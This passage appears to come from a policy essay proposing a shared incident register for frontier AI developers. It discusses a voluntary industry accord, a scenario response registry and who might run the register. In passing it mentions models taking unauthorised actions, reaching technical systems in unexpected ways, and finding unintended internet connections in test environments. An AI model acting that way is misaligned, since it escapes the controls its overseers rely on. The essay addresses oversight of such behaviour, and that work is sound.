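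A voluntary agreement could supply some of the missing parts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, report. On 3 December they agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, which lists xAI's parent company, SpaceX, in its place:

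| Date | What the companies agreed to |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 (an aim) | Have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls should ensure that models don't access technical systems in unexpected ways, which is close to the register entry in the previous section. A sector register would naturally go to the internal team, and the auditor could check what the team did with it. But the accord is voluntary and covers only half of the twelve companies with frameworks.

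A convenor could check with little effort whether each developer is ready to use the register. It could send each one a single row and ask, a month later, who received it, what they compared it with and what they changed. A developer that couldn't answer would need to fix its own process for handling entries before a longer register could help.

### Profiles that age faster than models

If a developer released a major model every four months, four new models would appear during CASA's 18-month cycle. INPO's two-year inspection cycle would be slower still.

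Some parts of a row go out of date faster than others. A misconfigured network is dangerous whichever model finds it, so the environmental causes, the owner and most of the isolation controls can stay the same for a year or more. The rate of unauthorised actions, the worst credible consequence and the performance of monitors depend on the model. A convenor could revise the stable fields once a year and require new values for the others with each major release. Each value should be labelled with the model it came from, so that nobody mistakes an old result for a current one.

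Mengesha argues that AI can't rely on the slow learning by which older industries built up trust and common procedures. He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which adapts the risk register to failures that haven't happened yet. A public authority would keep a set of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud providers and agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

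A sector register could add this as a column. For the shared contractor, the entry might read: "If one customer finds an unintended internet connection, all customers stop their tests there that day and check." Companies may resist, because a written trigger limits their freedom to decide later, and they would all lose a day of testing to a false alarm. To encourage good plans, Mengesha suggests linking them to government contracts or access to public computing, or requiring bonds that a company forfeits if it fails to act. Such penalties might partly replace the pressure from insurers that INPO has behind it.

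### Who could run it

There are four obvious candidates for convenor.

| Candidate | What it offers | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six members and an exchange in use since March 2025 | The other six companies, power over members, and permission to use shared information in a register |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Backing from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a planned role in incident reporting | A launch, settled membership and stated powers |
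| EU AI Office | Mandatory reports of serious incidents and the power to fine | Routine sharing of lessons, and a safe way for firms to admit near misses |
| US agencies | A definition of near misses and two specialist centres | A general duty to report, adequate funding and clear independence from the White House |

In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the planned authority, a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not seem to have launched by early December.

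The AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up would write rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing and accredit auditors, according to 李's article for a Chinese financial news site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The organisers hadn't decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide testing with the US government's centre.

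The case for industry leadership is largely practical. Developers know how their systems fail, can act across borders and have money to hire specialists. Engineers may also admit to other engineers what they would hide from a regulator who could fine them. ETV Bharat reports that some in the industry doubt the US centre has the expertise or funding to examine the most advanced models. Waiting for a federally supervised body may also be unrealistic, since the draft order for one stalled.

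Critics fear that such a body would protect the companies that founded it. Whoever decides which models count as "frontier" also decides who must pay for tests, and 李 reports concerns that developers of open models would face a new barrier they had not helped design. Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, which spares them the burden but leaves the founders to set the terms.

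The founders could address much of this by separating the register from any certificate or licence. Any developer should be able to read the members' version after accepting its confidentiality rules, without passing a test or paying a large fee. Small developers, evaluators and people harmed by incidents should have seats on the body that approves the register's rows. INPO's board came entirely from its member utilities, with outsiders only on an advisory council. That structure would be a poor model for AI because many victims are not customers.

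The objection that such a body would lack force is harder to answer. The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI modelled it on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. But Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the new body's enforcement powers. FINRA has force because the law requires most US brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, and a federal agency supervises it. If the new body lacks those features, a developer that dislikes a finding could leave. Stan also quotes Bill Gates's view that self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

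A company acting alone can't discover that its rivals had incidents at the same contractor. This is a problem for the approach favored by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. Companies should take that responsibility, and a register needs owners who do.

The work could be divided along the lines of the nuclear arrangement. Industry engineers would compile the register under an independent director. A government would require developers to take part and to report serious incidents, and a regulator would do its own inspections of controls. The regulator would routinely see the register and general lessons. It could read a company's detailed near-miss reports on the company's premises, but couldn't fine the company solely because of an honest report.

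No country has all of these in place. The Forum could still start by amending its agreement to cover one register row and inviting the other six companies to contribute. A row on test environments would be a good choice, because the companies have recent incidents to compare, the remedy is cheap and the row reveals little about any company's models.
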